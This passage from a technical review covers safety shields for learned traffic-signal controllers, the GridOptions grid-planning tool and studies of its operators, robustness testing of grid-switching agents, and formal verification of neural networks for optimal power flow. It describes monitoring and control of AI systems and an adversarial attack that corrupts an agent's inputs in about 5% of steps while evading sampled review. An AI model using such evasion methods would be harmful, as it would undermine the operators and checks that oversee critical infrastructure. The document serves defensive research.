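|---|---|---|
| 50 seconds | wait reaches 55, still time to switch: **allowed** | green at 55 seconds: **allowed** |
| 55 seconds | wait reaches 60, too late to switch: **blocked** | green at 60 seconds: **allowed** |
| 60 seconds | breach | green at 65 seconds: breach |

If the east-west light is still green at 60 seconds, nobody has yet waited too long, but a breach is certain because clearance takes another 5 seconds. The shield must therefore block the extension at 55 seconds, since an alarm at 60 seconds would always be too late to prevent the breach.

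At 50 seconds the shield allows both choices, so the controller can follow whatever it has learned. A shield can either replace a forbidden command after the controller issues it or give the controller a list of permitted commands beforehand. If the junction leaves the winning region, for example after a power cut, the shield has no safe command left, so the designer needs to have chosen a fallback in advance, such as a fixed timing plan.

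Sometimes no shield can satisfy every rule. Suppose a third movement, a left turn, also needs a green, each green must last at least 30 seconds so that pedestrians can cross, and no movement may wait more than 60 seconds. A movement that waits for the other two must wait through two greens and three clearances, which take at least 75 seconds, and no ordering of the phases keeps all three movements within the limit. Trying to compute the shield would reveal this conflict before the system was installed. The designer would then have to relax one of the rules, and the city should decide whether to shorten the pedestrian crossing time or lengthen the maximum wait.

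### Shields on simulated streets

The first experiments with shields on learned traffic lights used penalties rather than a hard rule. In 2019 Pranger, Bloem, Könighofer and three colleagues trained a neural network by reinforcement learning to run junctions in the traffic simulator SUMO. They then computed a small shield for each junction, which counted the cars in each of four queues up to a limit of six. The shield incurred one penalty for unequal queues and another for each command it changed, and the designers chose a weight between 0 and 1 for the second penalty. They computed the shield for the worst commands the network could give, so its average penalty had an upper bound as long as traffic followed their model.

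For most weights, the shield changed well under 10% of commands. When the weight put only a very small penalty on changes, the shield intervened too often and total waiting time rose, because its crude model produced worse commands than the trained network. At a weight of 0.4, the shield reduced waiting even in the kind of traffic the network had trained on. At weights of 0.5 and above, it never intervened.

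One network, whose training had lacked variety, ran well for about half the simulation and then left the main road on red for good, causing queues across the whole simulated city. A test that ended at the halfway point would have missed this fault. The shield kept traffic moving by changing just 20 commands. The team also used a shield to give buses priority without retraining the network. This slowed other traffic.

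In *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*, Pranger, Bloem and colleagues (2020) went on to test shields that update themselves. In the first of two simulations, a single junction gave each direction 20 seconds of green, and after 500 seconds the share of cars from one road jumped to 65%. In the second, they placed shields at six junctions in a model of Helsinki and blocked part of a highway, which diverted drivers onto smaller roads. The shields cut total waiting time by orders of magnitude in both simulations.

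That is a huge improvement, but the baselines were weak. The first controller was a fixed plan that could not respond to any change, and the team had optimised the second for normal highway traffic. Ordinary actuated signals would also have detected the extra cars. The results therefore support using shields to repair a controller that has met unfamiliar traffic, but they don't show how much a shield adds to a good modern signal.

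The new method improved more clearly on speed. With queue counts up to nine cars, the 2019 method took 632 seconds to compute a shield and the new one took 0.16. With counts up to 30, the new method took about 15 seconds. It is faster because it estimates what the controller will probably do, whereas the older method prepared for the worst the controller could do. A shield that takes 15 seconds to compute can be replaced several times an hour, but it no longer protects against controller actions that the estimate did not include.

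### When the traffic model is wrong

The 60-second rule in the worked example depends only on the lights and a clock, so unusual traffic cannot break it. A rule about queues is more fragile because it also depends on how fast cars arrive. Suppose a side road has room for 12 cars before the queue blocks the junction behind, and the model assumes that at most two cars arrive every 5 seconds. Up to two more can arrive during clearance, so the controller must end the main road's green while the queue is no longer than 10 cars. The shield therefore allows another 5 seconds of main-road green when the queue is 8 cars or fewer, and blocks it at 9 or more.

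Now a nearby road closes and three cars arrive every 5 seconds. At a queue of 8 the shield allows the extension, and the queue grows to 11. After clearance it is 14, and the road is blocked even though the shield worked as designed. Könighofer and colleagues stress that a shield's guarantee is always relative to its model, and that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly. This is a serious limitation for a camera-based system like Haidian's. The conflict monitor avoids this problem because it checks the signals to the lamps by measuring them directly.

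Pranger and colleagues respond by keeping the model up to date. For each situation at the junction, their software counts how often each outcome follows. After every observation, it multiplies the old counts by a factor below one, so that older observations count for less, and adds one to the count for the outcome that just occurred. The estimated probability of an outcome is its count divided by the total. Every 500 seconds, the software computes a new shield from these estimates. It also raises the limit on queue counts if longer queues have appeared. In one test, the limit rose from 3 cars to 14.

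An adaptive shield is still out of date for up to 500 seconds, more than eight minutes, and a crash can block a junction much sooner than that. Its estimates are also noisy. The experiments used a factor of 0.3, at which the total count for a given situation settles at 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.4, so the latest observation makes up 70% of the estimate. This lets the shield respond quickly when the aim is to shorten queues, but the estimates would be a poor basis for promising that something dangerous almost never happens.

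*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) addresses that second problem. It shows that shields built on single best estimates can fail to enforce their safety limit. Its method learns a range for each probability that contains the true value with high confidence, then computes a shield that is safe for the worst values in the range. For instance, if 100 observations include no sudden surge of cars, a simple count puts the chance of a surge at zero, although a rate of 3% would also fit the data. A robust shield is computed to be safe at 3% too. As data accumulate, the ranges narrow and the shield intervenes less.

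However, more data help only if the street stays the same. Observations from before a road closure don't show how traffic will behave after it. A city would need both ranges wide enough to cover the uncertainty and a way to discard old data when the traffic changes. Safety rules also change, for example when a school opens nearby. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) point out that current shields are mostly static, designed around one objective fixed in advance. They work on adapting shields during operation.

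When a rule tolerates a small probability of failure, no shield can both guarantee safety and leave every acceptable controller alone, as Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of decisions with uncertain results.) In their example, a system enters one of two situations with equal probability, and in each the controller can choose a safe action or one that certainly ends badly. The rule allows a bad outcome at most half the time, so an acceptable controller may take the risk in one situation but not both. The shield has no information about what the controller would have done in the situation that didn't occur. To guarantee safety, it must therefore forbid the risky action in at least one situation, which blocks an acceptable controller that takes the risk only there.

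A shield with a real guarantee will therefore sometimes override good signal timings in a city. The paper also shows that a popular kind of probabilistic shield, which judges each action separately, gives no overall guarantee, because small permitted risks can add up. An engineer who wants a guarantee at a junction would do better with hard rules about waits and clearance times, because a shield that enforces such rules can be both safe and as permissive as possible.

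### Learned signals against actuated ones

Many studies compare learned signal control with fixed timings, which are easy to beat. Signals in the United States usually use actuated control, in which detectors extend a green light while cars keep coming. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026) compared learned control with actuated control, a harder baseline to beat, at a hypothetical four-way junction in the traffic simulator SUMO. They optimised the actuated signals separately for each traffic pattern, which made the comparison fair.

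Learned control reduced average delay by 11 to 32%, depending on the movement, when traffic followed the pattern it had trained on. The researchers then tried an unfamiliar pattern with much heavier eastbound traffic. A network trained on one pattern did worse than actuated signals for eastbound traffic going straight or turning left. A second network, trained on three patterns, beat actuated signals on most movements, but its test was somewhat easier because the new pattern was more like one it had trained on. On the study's scale of dissimilarity, where 0 means identical, the new pattern was 0.60 from the first network's only training pattern and 0.35 from the closest of the second network's three. Varied training clearly helps, but a city should still check how much its worst traffic day differs from the training data.

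Even the better network slightly lengthened delays for two left turns that carried only 60 cars an hour. It had learned to minimise total delay, and a movement with few cars adds little to the total. The network chose which movements to serve next, within constraints on minimum green times, clearance and compatible phases. The listed constraints do not include a maximum wait, so a shield like the one in the worked example would fit naturally here.

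In *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, Alsaqabi (2026) limited the software more tightly. The software controlled signals in a simulation of a real junction in Kuwait, with traffic based on real counts. It could choose only the length of each green, between 15 and 60 seconds, while the order of the four phases stayed fixed. Nobody could therefore wait longer than 192 seconds (three 60-second greens and four 3-second yellows), whatever the software did. That is a long wait, but an engineer can check the limit by hand, and it needs no shield or traffic model.

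Average delay with the learned controller was 27.2 seconds per vehicle, compared with 41.5 for the actuated signals and 50.7 for fixed timings. The learned controller still had the lowest delay when traffic rose or fell by 15%, and on weekends after training only on weekdays. The actuated signals were probably a weaker comparison than the ones Kwesiga and colleagues used. They set the length of each green by a formula based on the number of queued cars, whereas a typical actuated signal keeps checking for cars and ends the green when they stop coming. The 34% reduction in delay relative to the actuated signals may therefore overstate what a city with good detectors would gain.

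Alsaqabi also tested a reward based only on the number of cars that got through, without the penalties for queues and waiting. Average delay rose to 76.6 seconds, more than 50% longer than with fixed timings. This is probably because every controller in the main test let through almost the same number of cars in a day, about 36,200, so the reward hardly distinguished good timings from bad ones. The mistake would be easy to make, because getting as many cars through as possible sounds like a sensible goal.

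Neither study tested what happens when sensors break, and Alsaqabi also left out crashes and bad weather. Shanghai and Beijing have to deal with all three on live streets. A simple first check would be to disconnect one detector or camera in the simulator and see whether the software stops giving that approach a green light because it appears empty.

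## A recommendation tool in the Dutch grid control room

At TenneT, the transmission system operator that runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, a tool called GridOptions proposes changes the evening before. Operators decide whether to make them, whereas software in Shanghai and Beijing changes traffic lights by itself within minutes. GridOptions was one of the first AI-based decision-support systems in a transmission system operator's control room.

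### Congestion and its remedies

A line that carries too much current heats up and expands, and protective equipment eventually disconnects it. In *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues define congestion as a breach of the grid's limits on heat, voltage or stability. A breach that would occur only after a failure also counts, because under the N-1 rule the grid must normally survive the loss of any one element, such as a line or transformer.

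Operators can relieve congestion by paying power plants to change their output, which is called redispatch. They can also change how the grid is connected, by switching off a line or splitting a substation. The lines, power plants and customers at a substation connect to thick conductors called busbars. A switch called a coupler often joins two busbars, and opening it splits the substation into two connection points. Opening a coupler costs almost nothing, while TenneT's redispatch costs have risen sharply.

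Suppose solar parks send 180 MW from one substation to a city over four lines, each with a limit of 100 MW. Two lines are short. The other two are long and have three times the reactance (opposition to alternating current), so each carries a third as much power as a short line. Opening the coupler leaves the short lines and half the solar output on one busbar, and the long lines and the remaining output on the other.

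| | Each short line | Each long line | One short line if the other fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupler closed | 67.5 MW | 22.5 MW | 108 MW |
| Coupler open | 45 MW | 45 MW | 90 MW |

With the coupler closed, every line is well below its limit, but the grid breaks the N-1 rule because the failure of one short line would overload the other. Opening the coupler forces more power onto the long lines and solves the problem. The alternative is to pay the solar parks to cut their output by about 13 MW.

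However, the solution depends on the forecast. If clouds leave 110 MW on the busbar with the short lines and 70 MW on the other, the failure of one short line would put all 110 MW on the remaining one, which is slightly worse than if the operator had left the coupler closed.

### How GridOptions finds a plan

*GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues) describes the first version, which covers part of the 110 kV grid with nine controllable substations. Cheap land has attracted solar parks to the area. A plan specifies the layout of these substations for every hour of the next day. Operators check the next day's grid security in the evening, so they can wait about an hour for an answer.

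A permitted layout has at most three open couplers and at least two lines on each busbar, and no single failure may cut off part of the grid. The tool first calculates the flows for every permitted layout in every hour, with all elements working and after each single failure. It uses DC load flow, a fast approximation that ignores losses and voltage differences. It then keeps the layouts that stay within limits for the most consecutive hours.

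Next, it links these layouts into plans. It scores each possible step from one hour to the next with a weighted sum of line loading, switching and open couplers, then uses a standard shortest-path method to find the route through the day with the lowest total score. There is no correct way to weigh slightly lower loading against one more switching action, so the tool repeats the calculation with many random sets of weights, each of which can produce a different plan. It groups the results by the substations they affect and picks the best few from each group, usually 20 to 30 plans in all.

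Finally, the tool runs these plans through the full power-flow simulator that TenneT already uses in operations. This should catch plans that looked safe only because of the approximation, but not forecast errors, since both calculations use the same forecast.

Operators see the plans in a table that gives, for each hour, the highest line loading, the number of open couplers and the number of substations to change, with high loadings marked in yellow and red. They can open a plan to see the effect of each possible failure and the exact switches involved. The tool sends no commands to the grid. Operators choose which forecast to use, decide whether the congestion needs action, pick a plan and arrange the switching, sometimes by telephone. They must also consider what the search leaves out, including redispatch and the grid's stability in the seconds after a disturbance.

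GridOptions is AI in the older sense of a program that searches a huge number of possibilities. None of the steps above uses a model trained on data, and Viebahn and colleagues mention machine learning only as a possible way to make the tool faster. An engineer can trace why any plan received its score.

In the first, even simpler deployment, TenneT ran the search offline on past days and gave operators a fixed shortlist of plans, which the tool simulated each evening against the new forecast. Staff updated the shortlist perhaps once a month, after going through new plans with the operators. TenneT kept the list fixed partly to save computing time and partly because operators must understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they use it, and a new set every evening could overwhelm them. Faster computers solve only the first problem. IT Brief UK's *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for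 faster grid checks* (April 2026) reported that a new TenneT platform had made standard security checks at least ten times faster.

### How good are the plans?

Simple plans often cut the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20%, according to Viebahn and colleagues. They also report a significant improvement over the plans operators often consider, but give no figures. That comparison matters more, because operators already switch substations without the tool. *Investigating Network Topology Optimization in the German Transmission Grid* found that better switching could in theory improve the study's optimisation target by up to 50.7%, but day-ahead planning already achieved about 70% of that. A perfect tool would therefore have added about 15 percentage points.

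A list of plans can also omit the best ones, and an operator cannot easily notice. Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, measured this problem for one kind of search. The team, which included TenneT staff, used data from a day so congested that the normal layout was at or above its N-1 limit in every hour. Their exact method treats consecutive hours with the same layout as one block, which leaves few enough combinations to find every plan that no other plan beats on all four of TenneT's criteria: loading, the number of open couplers, the number of switching times and the hours away from the normal layout.

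Once the flows for each layout were available, the exact method took less than three minutes to find 83 plans, each with a different trade-off. Some of these plans avoided every overload with a single change of layout during the day. An evolutionary search, which repeatedly combines and alters promising plans, found at most nine of the 83 in 30 minutes. It found no plan that avoided every overload. An operator who saw only its results might have concluded that switching couldn't solve the problem and paid for redispatch instead.

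Groeneveld and colleagues did not test GridOptions, but its filtering and random weights could also cause it to miss good plans. They have so far used their own method only with the DC approximation, so its best plans still need a full simulation.

### A study of all eight users

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, studied all eight of the tool's users, who were senior operators. In the control room, each operator answered a questionnaire about trust and worked through 11 small tasks. Three of them later did freer tasks while the researchers recorded them, and then rated workload and usability. The researchers chose two of the three for doing very well in the first round and the third for doing less well.

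| Measure | Score (0–100) | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust in AI tools | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 |
| Match with the steps designers expected | 100 | 3 |
| Consistency between operators | 99.3 | 3 |

Four operators completed every task without help. Two asked only about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often, but nobody failed a task. The lowest usability ratings, 3 to 4 out of 5, were for how well the tool was integrated. The operators had little experience of AI tools and were neutral about relying on them. A workload score of zero is good, but it also suggests that the tasks were much easier than control room work on a difficult evening.

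These results show that operators can use GridOptions and that those who rated it liked it. They don't show whether operators rely on it appropriately, because the tasks tested whether they could navigate the tool and never included a poor recommendation. The study therefore couldn't distinguish operators who spot bad recommendations from those who accept every one. A pleasant, undemanding tool could even encourage people to check its recommendations less.

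Operators sometimes skipped the drawings that show the exact switching actions because they already knew the actions. This saves time when the shortlist is familiar, but operators could easily miss an error in the drawing or a switch that is out of service.

The tool's designers argue that it reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance because it gives evidence for and against several plans instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. This is plausible, since operators have to compare the plans to some extent. But an operator in a hurry could still pick the row with the least red, and the study did not measure how operators chose.

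A better test would ask operators for their own plan before they see the list, and would sometimes plant a flawed plan among the good ones. It would need many repetitions. Even if each of the eight operators caught one planted flaw, operators might still miss about 30% of such flaws, because at that rate all eight would catch theirs about 6% of the time (0.7⁸). Groeneveld and colleagues' exact method could help with the scoring by showing whether a better plan was available than the one the operator chose.

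### Letting operators steer the search

GridOptions sends information only from the tool to the operator. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, explored how operators could direct the search themselves. The work is closely related to Koster's (2025) master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*. In two sessions in TenneT's control room, senior and regional operators thought aloud about their decisions. The main finding was that operators have time a day ahead, when the forecasts disagree, but have to act fast in real time, when they know what the problem is.

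The designers therefore proposed three ways of working:

- **Real time:** a line fails, and the operator tells the software to search one region for under five minutes. The software returns a few options, and the operator adopts one.
- **Later the same day:** the operator fixes one good substation layout and asks for a second change that complements it. The result is a set of plans to adopt step by step, and the software raises an alert if new forecasts make them less effective.
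- **Day ahead:** the operator picks two conflicting forecasts, gets plans for each, and asks the software to test each plan against the other forecast.

The day-ahead method addresses the weakness in the solar example, where a good split became a bad one when the clouds moved.

The prototype puts all three on one screen. The top panel is a timeline of expected congestion up to 48 hours ahead, the middle one holds the operator's saved plans, and the bottom one tracks the searches they have requested. Koster and colleagues report no test of the prototype with operators, so its benefits are still hypothetical. The tool could also introduce a new kind of error. An operator who first locks in the wrong substation would get the best plans that include that mistake, and might trust those plans more for having helped make them.

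Steering could still be valuable because operators know many things that are hard to write into a program. *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids* (2026) uses interviews with European grid companies to list the constraints that a practical tool must respect, and attributes the slow adoption of such tools partly to neglect of these constraints. In *Feedback-Driven Topology Optimization in Transmission Grids*, Gardner, Preuschoff and colleagues (2026) propose using expert feedback to guide the search instead of modelling every constraint in advance, and they too have a prototype interface.

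### AI4REALNET and its tests

TenneT and the French grid company RTE are partners in AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic. The project has a budget of about €4 million and runs from October 2023 to March 2027, according to Bessa in *AINETUS*. The framework by Leyli-abadi and colleagues comes from this project and offers a choice between full human control, joint decisions and supervised automation.

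GridOptions leaves full control with the operator and, as Leyli-abadi and colleagues note, doesn't yet quantify its uncertainty. They argue that it should move beyond assistance only after it has demonstrated reliability, robustness and explainability. This is sensible because an operator who chooses every plan can compensate for some weaknesses that would be dangerous in software that acts alone.

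The project has started to measure robustness. In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) tested a learned switching agent on a simulated grid with 14 substations. They corrupted the agent's input data, as a broken sensor or a hacker might, but left the simulated grid unchanged. With a 20% chance of a new random error at each five-minute step, the agent kept the grid running for about 95% as long as it did with clean data. A second program, trained to attack at the worst moments, cut this to below 30%.

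The attacker did this by changing the agent's action in only about 5% of steps. An engineer who reviewed a random sample of the agent's decisions would have found almost all of them unaffected. Some attacks replaced measurements with zero or a very large number, which a simple plausibility check might catch. Others changed values by at most 10%, and earlier research suggests grid software may not detect changes of that size. Tjhay and colleagues leave open what level of robustness would be enough for certification.

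Research on workload and trust is less advanced. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's report to September 2025, lists 62 performance indicators, 12 test scenarios and protocols for measuring workload, trust and user experience, but contains no results from operators. The partners planned to integrate the software components at RTE in April 2026. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports that they are releasing the platform as open source. There appear to be no published results from trials with operators in 2026.

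### Warnings or constant advice

An assistant can advise the operator all the time, or it can work in the background and alert the operator when it is likely to fail. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a design of the second kind by Marot and others, in which an agent sends an alarm when confidence in its action is low, so that the operator can step in before a crisis. Bessa's presentation includes a tool for the same purpose, which predicts when a switching agent will fail.

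The value of an alarm depends on how well the software can predict its own failures. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 situations and would get 20 wrong. An alarm that catches 90% of the failures and goes off needlessly in 5% of the other cases would sound 67 times. It would be justified only 18 of those times, and it would miss two failures. Operators would have far fewer cases to review, but they might learn to dismiss the alarms and to assume the agent is right whenever no alarm sounds.

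The alarm also has to come early enough. Mussi and colleagues use the term "last time to decide" for the deadline minus the time an action needs. If a line will disconnect at 16:00 and switching takes ten minutes, the operator must decide by 15:50. If the only remedy is to start a power plant that needs two hours, an alarm at 15:30 comes too late.

Constant advice keeps the operator familiar with the situation, so they don't have to take over a hard case with no preparation. It also regularly shows them how good the advice is. But people may stop checking advice that is nearly always right. Tjhay and colleagues' use case is a compromise in which each recommendation comes with its predicted effect and a confidence level, and the operator can accept it, ask for more information or look for another action.

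The right choice depends mostly on whether the software or an operator acts. Software that switches the grid by itself needs an alarm, because nobody reviews its routine decisions. For a tool like GridOptions, which operators open every evening, showing how uncertain each plan is would be more useful than alerting them only when confidence drops.

### Will operators lose their skill?

*Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators*, written by researchers at RTE, counts over-reliance and loss of skill among the most damaging risks for control rooms. Operators gain deep knowledge of their part of the grid through their work. If persuasive recommendations replace that work, operators may be unable to cope when the software fails, which is probably when the problem is hardest. The paper proposes that operators train regularly and solve problems by hand.

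However, there is a good argument that a tool that shows operators new solutions could help them keep their skills up to date. The same paper points out that the energy transition is changing how power flows, so familiar solutions may stop working, and that learning a different system can take an operator months. Skills can therefore become outdated even without AI. TenneT's monthly discussions of new plans might help operators keep up. Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest going further by letting operators enter their own plans and compare them with the tool's, and by alerting them when a recommendation is unfamiliar.

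None of this work measured operators' skill over time, so the dispute is still about what is likely. The fixed shortlist probably protects operators' understanding of the plans on it, but it does less to protect their ability to invent a plan, which they would need in an emergency the shortlist doesn't cover. TenneT could test this by having operators write their own plan on some evenings before they open GridOptions, and checking whether those plans get worse over the years. The same records would also show how the tool changes their decisions.

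### Learned switching and language models

Some grid software is already in live use. NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, found that 13 transmission operators had partly developed and operational tools for optimising grid layouts, but it considers the technology to be at an early stage. Swissgrid, the Swiss operator, has given software more authority in a different task. A fully automatic tool chooses and activates control energy, the reserve power that balances supply and demand, while operators keep an overview. Fraunhofer's GridCompanion assistant has run in a control-room laboratory, according to VDE dialog's *Grid operations* (2026).

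Learned switching agents have made substantial progress in simulation. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) adapts AlphaZero, a method known for mastering board games, which looks ahead by trying out sequences of moves. On a simulated grid with 14 substations, the best agent kept the power on for an average of 98.43% of a four-week scenario, compared with 91.8% for a strong learned agent without this kind of look-ahead and 10.5% for doing nothing.

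A simple reward for keeping the grid running worked better than more elaborate ones, including one that reached only about 56%. But in the traffic simulation from Kuwait, the simplest reward did much worse than a detailed one, so designers can't rely on a general rule about how detailed a reward should be.

For a real grid, 98.43% would be far too low. If failed scenarios ended halfway through on average, about 3% of all scenarios would end in a blackout, or roughly one every two and a half years. The figure is also somewhat inflated, because it averages the best performance reached in each of four training runs. The test grid is tiny, with 405 possible switching actions. The Dutch region that Groeneveld and colleagues studied had up to 39,180 possible layouts in a single hour. An agent like this could still be useful for proposing plans quickly, provided that a trusted simulator checks them,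 as in GridOptions.

Language models are starting to help engineers with the studies they carry out before making decisions. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes a system at RTE in which an engineer asks a question in ordinary language. One AI agent breaks it into steps, the engineer approves the plan, and other agents run the steps in RTE's grid simulator and summarise the results. In preliminary tests on standard test grids and models of RTE's real network, an agent completed an N-1 analysis. The researchers have not yet published success rates, and the system is not in operational use.

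The simulator calculates the power flows in such a study, so the language model does not have to. But the model can still choose the wrong line, load an old version of the grid or leave an important overload out of its summary, any of which could mislead an operator even if the simulator's calculations are correct. RTE's software can export the steps of a study as a program. Another engineer can find such mistakes by reading the program and running it again, but someone has to take the time to do this.

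## Proving limits on a neural network that sets power plant output

GridOptions and RTE's study assistant both calculate power flows with a simulator that engineers already trust. Other researchers have trained neural networks to replace such calculations, because a network can run up to tens of thousands of times faster. Its results are usually good, but an engineer cannot tell from the weights whether an unusual pattern of demand would lead it to assign a power plant more output than the plant can produce. Formal verification can determine this for every pattern in a stated range, at least for fairly small neural networks. The work so far uses standard test grids, not real ones.

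### The cheapest way to meet demand

A grid with several power plants can usually meet the same demand in many ways. Optimal power flow is the problem of finding the cheapest one that keeps every plant and line within its limits. In its simpler version, which uses the same DC approximation as GridOptions' first search, the task is to choose the output pᵢ of each plant i so as to

- minimise total cost, c₁p₁ + c₂p₂ + …, where cᵢ is the cost of one megawatt from plant i
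- balance every node (a point where lines, plants or customers connect): generation − demand = power leaving along the lines
- respect every line's limit: −F ≤ b(θ₁ − θ₂) ≤ F
- respect every plant's limits: pᵢᵐⁱⁿ ≤ pᵢ ≤ pᵢᵐᵃˣ

The middle part of the line limit is the flow, which depends on a constant b for the line and on the difference between the voltage angles θ at its two ends. This difference is how far the alternating voltage at one end runs ahead of the voltage at the other. All these conditions are linear, so ordinary software solves the problem reliably.

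The full AC version also requires the voltage at each node to stay within limits, Vᵐⁱⁿ ≤ V ≤ Vᵐᵃˣ. It includes reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work but affects the voltage. Engineers describe each voltage and current by two numbers, v = (vʳ, vⁱ) and i = (iʳ, iⁱ). The active and reactive power at a node are then

p = vʳiʳ + vⁱiⁱ and q = vⁱiʳ − vʳiⁱ

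The currents depend on the voltages, so these formulas multiply unknowns by one another. This makes the problem much harder, and a solver can return a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the cheapest overall.

Wind and solar power make tomorrow's flows uncertain, so a grid company may want to solve the problem for thousands of possible combinations of weather and demand, and again as forecasts change. A neural network trained on solved examples takes the demands as input and computes the plant outputs in a few rounds of multiplication and addition.

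### From a network to a set of inequalities

Suppose a tiny network sets the output of one plant from total demand d, which can be anything from 0 to 100 MW. The plant's limit is 88 MW, and the network has two units:

output = 0.9d + 0.5 max(0, d − 60) − 2 max(0, d − 85)

An engineer tests the network at every 10 MW of demand. The highest outputs are 82 MW at a demand of 80 MW and 86 MW at a demand of 90 MW, so every test passes. But at a demand of 85 MW, the output is 76.5 + 12.5 = 89 MW, which is 1 MW over the limit.

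The output exceeds the limit only when demand is between about 84.3 and 86.7 MW. Even a hundred tests at random demands would have a 9% chance of missing that range. With one input, the engineer could test more closely spaced demands. This is impractical for a grid with 99 separate demands, because testing every combination of just their highest and lowest values would take 2⁹⁹ tests.

Verification uses the fact that each unit is either off, with an output of zero, or on, in which case it passes its input through unchanged. Call the first unit's output a₁ and let s₁ be 0 when the unit is off and 1 when it is on. The unit's input, d − 60, ranges from −60 to 40, and four inequalities describe the unit exactly:

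- a₁ ≥ 0
- a₁ ≥ d − 60
- a₁ ≤ 40s₁
- a₁ ≤ d − 60 + 60(1 − s₁)

If s₁ is 0, the first and third force a₁ to be zero. If s₁ is 1, the second and fourth force it to equal d − 60. The second unit needs the same four inequalities with 85 in place of 60 and 15 in place of 40. A solver then looks for the demand that maximises the violation, 0.9d + 0.5a₁ − 2a₂ − 88. This is a mixed-integer linear program, because some variables are whole numbers and everything else is linear. Here it has only four cases:

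| First unit | Second unit | Demand (MW) | Output | Highest output (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 to 60 | 0.9d | 54 |
| on | off | 60 to 85 | 1.4d − 30 | 89 |
| on | on | 85 to 100 | 140 − 0.6d | 89 |
| off | on | impossible | | |

The worst possible violation is therefore 1 MW. The solver also returns the demand that causes it, 85 MW, so the engineer can add that case to the training data.

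A network with 150 units has 2¹⁵⁰ on-off combinations, too many to list, so solvers use branch and bound. They fix some units as on or off and calculate a limit on how large a violation could be, whatever the remaining units do. If that limit is no worse than a violation they have already found, they discard every combination with those fixed settings.

### How much testing missed

Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, introduced this way of finding the worst case for neural networks that solve optimal power flow. They used the DC version of the problem on seven test grids with 9 to 300 nodes. Each demand could vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. For each grid, they solved 100,000 cases, trained networks on 80,000 of them and tested on the rest. The networks had three layers of 50 units, and their average error on the test cases was below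 1% of the plants' output range.

The table compares the largest violation across all 100,000 cases with the largest possible violation. The figures are in megawatts, averaged over five networks for each grid.

| Grid | Plant limits: worst case found | Plant limits: worst case proved | Line limits: worst case found | Line limits: worst case proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 nodes | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
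| 57 nodes | 4.2 | 23.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 118 nodes | 149.4 | 997.8 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 300 nodes | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

Across all seven grids, the proved worst case was on average 6.7 times the worst found among the 100,000 cases. For lines on the 118-node grid, it was almost 33 times. The solver ran until these answers were exact, so the entire difference comes from worse cases that the 100,000 missed. The 57-node result is encouraging because it shows that no permitted demand could make the neural networks for that grid overload a line.

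The worst cases may never happen. If demands vary separately, one district can be at 60% of its maximum while the district next door is at 100%, but on a normal day the two would rise and fall together. This is a fair criticism of the range of demands, but the method allows the range to be changed. Venzke and colleagues allow any range that linear inequalities can describe, so an engineer could add a rule that neighbouring demands differ by at most 20 percentage points. The solver would then skip patterns with larger differences, and the proof would not cover them, although a local power cut can cause them.

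The worst cases were at the edges of the demand range. On three of the grids, when the researchers narrowed the range from 60–100% to 68–92%, every worst-case figure fell to less than a fifth of its original value. A practical remedy is therefore to train a network on a wider range of demand than it will face in use.

One plant on each grid, the slack plant, makes up any difference between total demand and the output the neural network sets for the other plants, so small errors at those plants add up there. The proofs also showed that in 18 of the 35 networks, the worst violation of a plant limit was at the slack plant.

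Extra cost was a much smaller problem. On the five grids with up to 118 nodes, a network's choice could exceed the cost of the best one by at most 3.8% of the cost of running the grid at full demand. The solver could not finish this calculation within three hours for the two largest grids. Calculating the violation limits took about five minutes per network on a laptop.

### Exact answers and quick bounds

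Exact search becomes slow as networks grow. The alternative is to replace each unit with straight lines that are guaranteed to lie above or below it, then calculate a limit on the output directly.

In the small example, the first unit's output is never above 0.4d, the straight line from 0 at no demand to 40 at full demand. The second unit's output is never below zero. The plant's output is therefore at most 0.9d + 0.2d = 1.1d, or 110 MW at full demand. This bound is correct but nearly useless, because it is so far above the true maximum of 89 MW.

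Choosing a better line improves the limit. Any line α(d − 85), with α between 0 and 1, stays at or below the second unit's output. With α = 0.55, the terms in d cancel, so the limit is 93.5 MW at any demand. The problem can then be split at a demand of 85 MW. Below that, the second unit is off and the line for the first unit can be lower, which gives a limit of 89 MW. Above it, both units are on and the formula is exact, which also gives a limit of 89 MW.

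| Method | Proved limit on output | Conclusion if the plant can produce 95 MW | Conclusion if it can produce 90 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lines | 110 MW | none | none |
| Adjusted lines | 93.5 MW | safe | none |
| Adjusted lines and one split | 89 MW | safe | safe |

A loose bound can prove a network safe only if the network stays within its safety limits by a large enough margin. Otherwise, the bound gives the engineer no reason to approve or reject the network.

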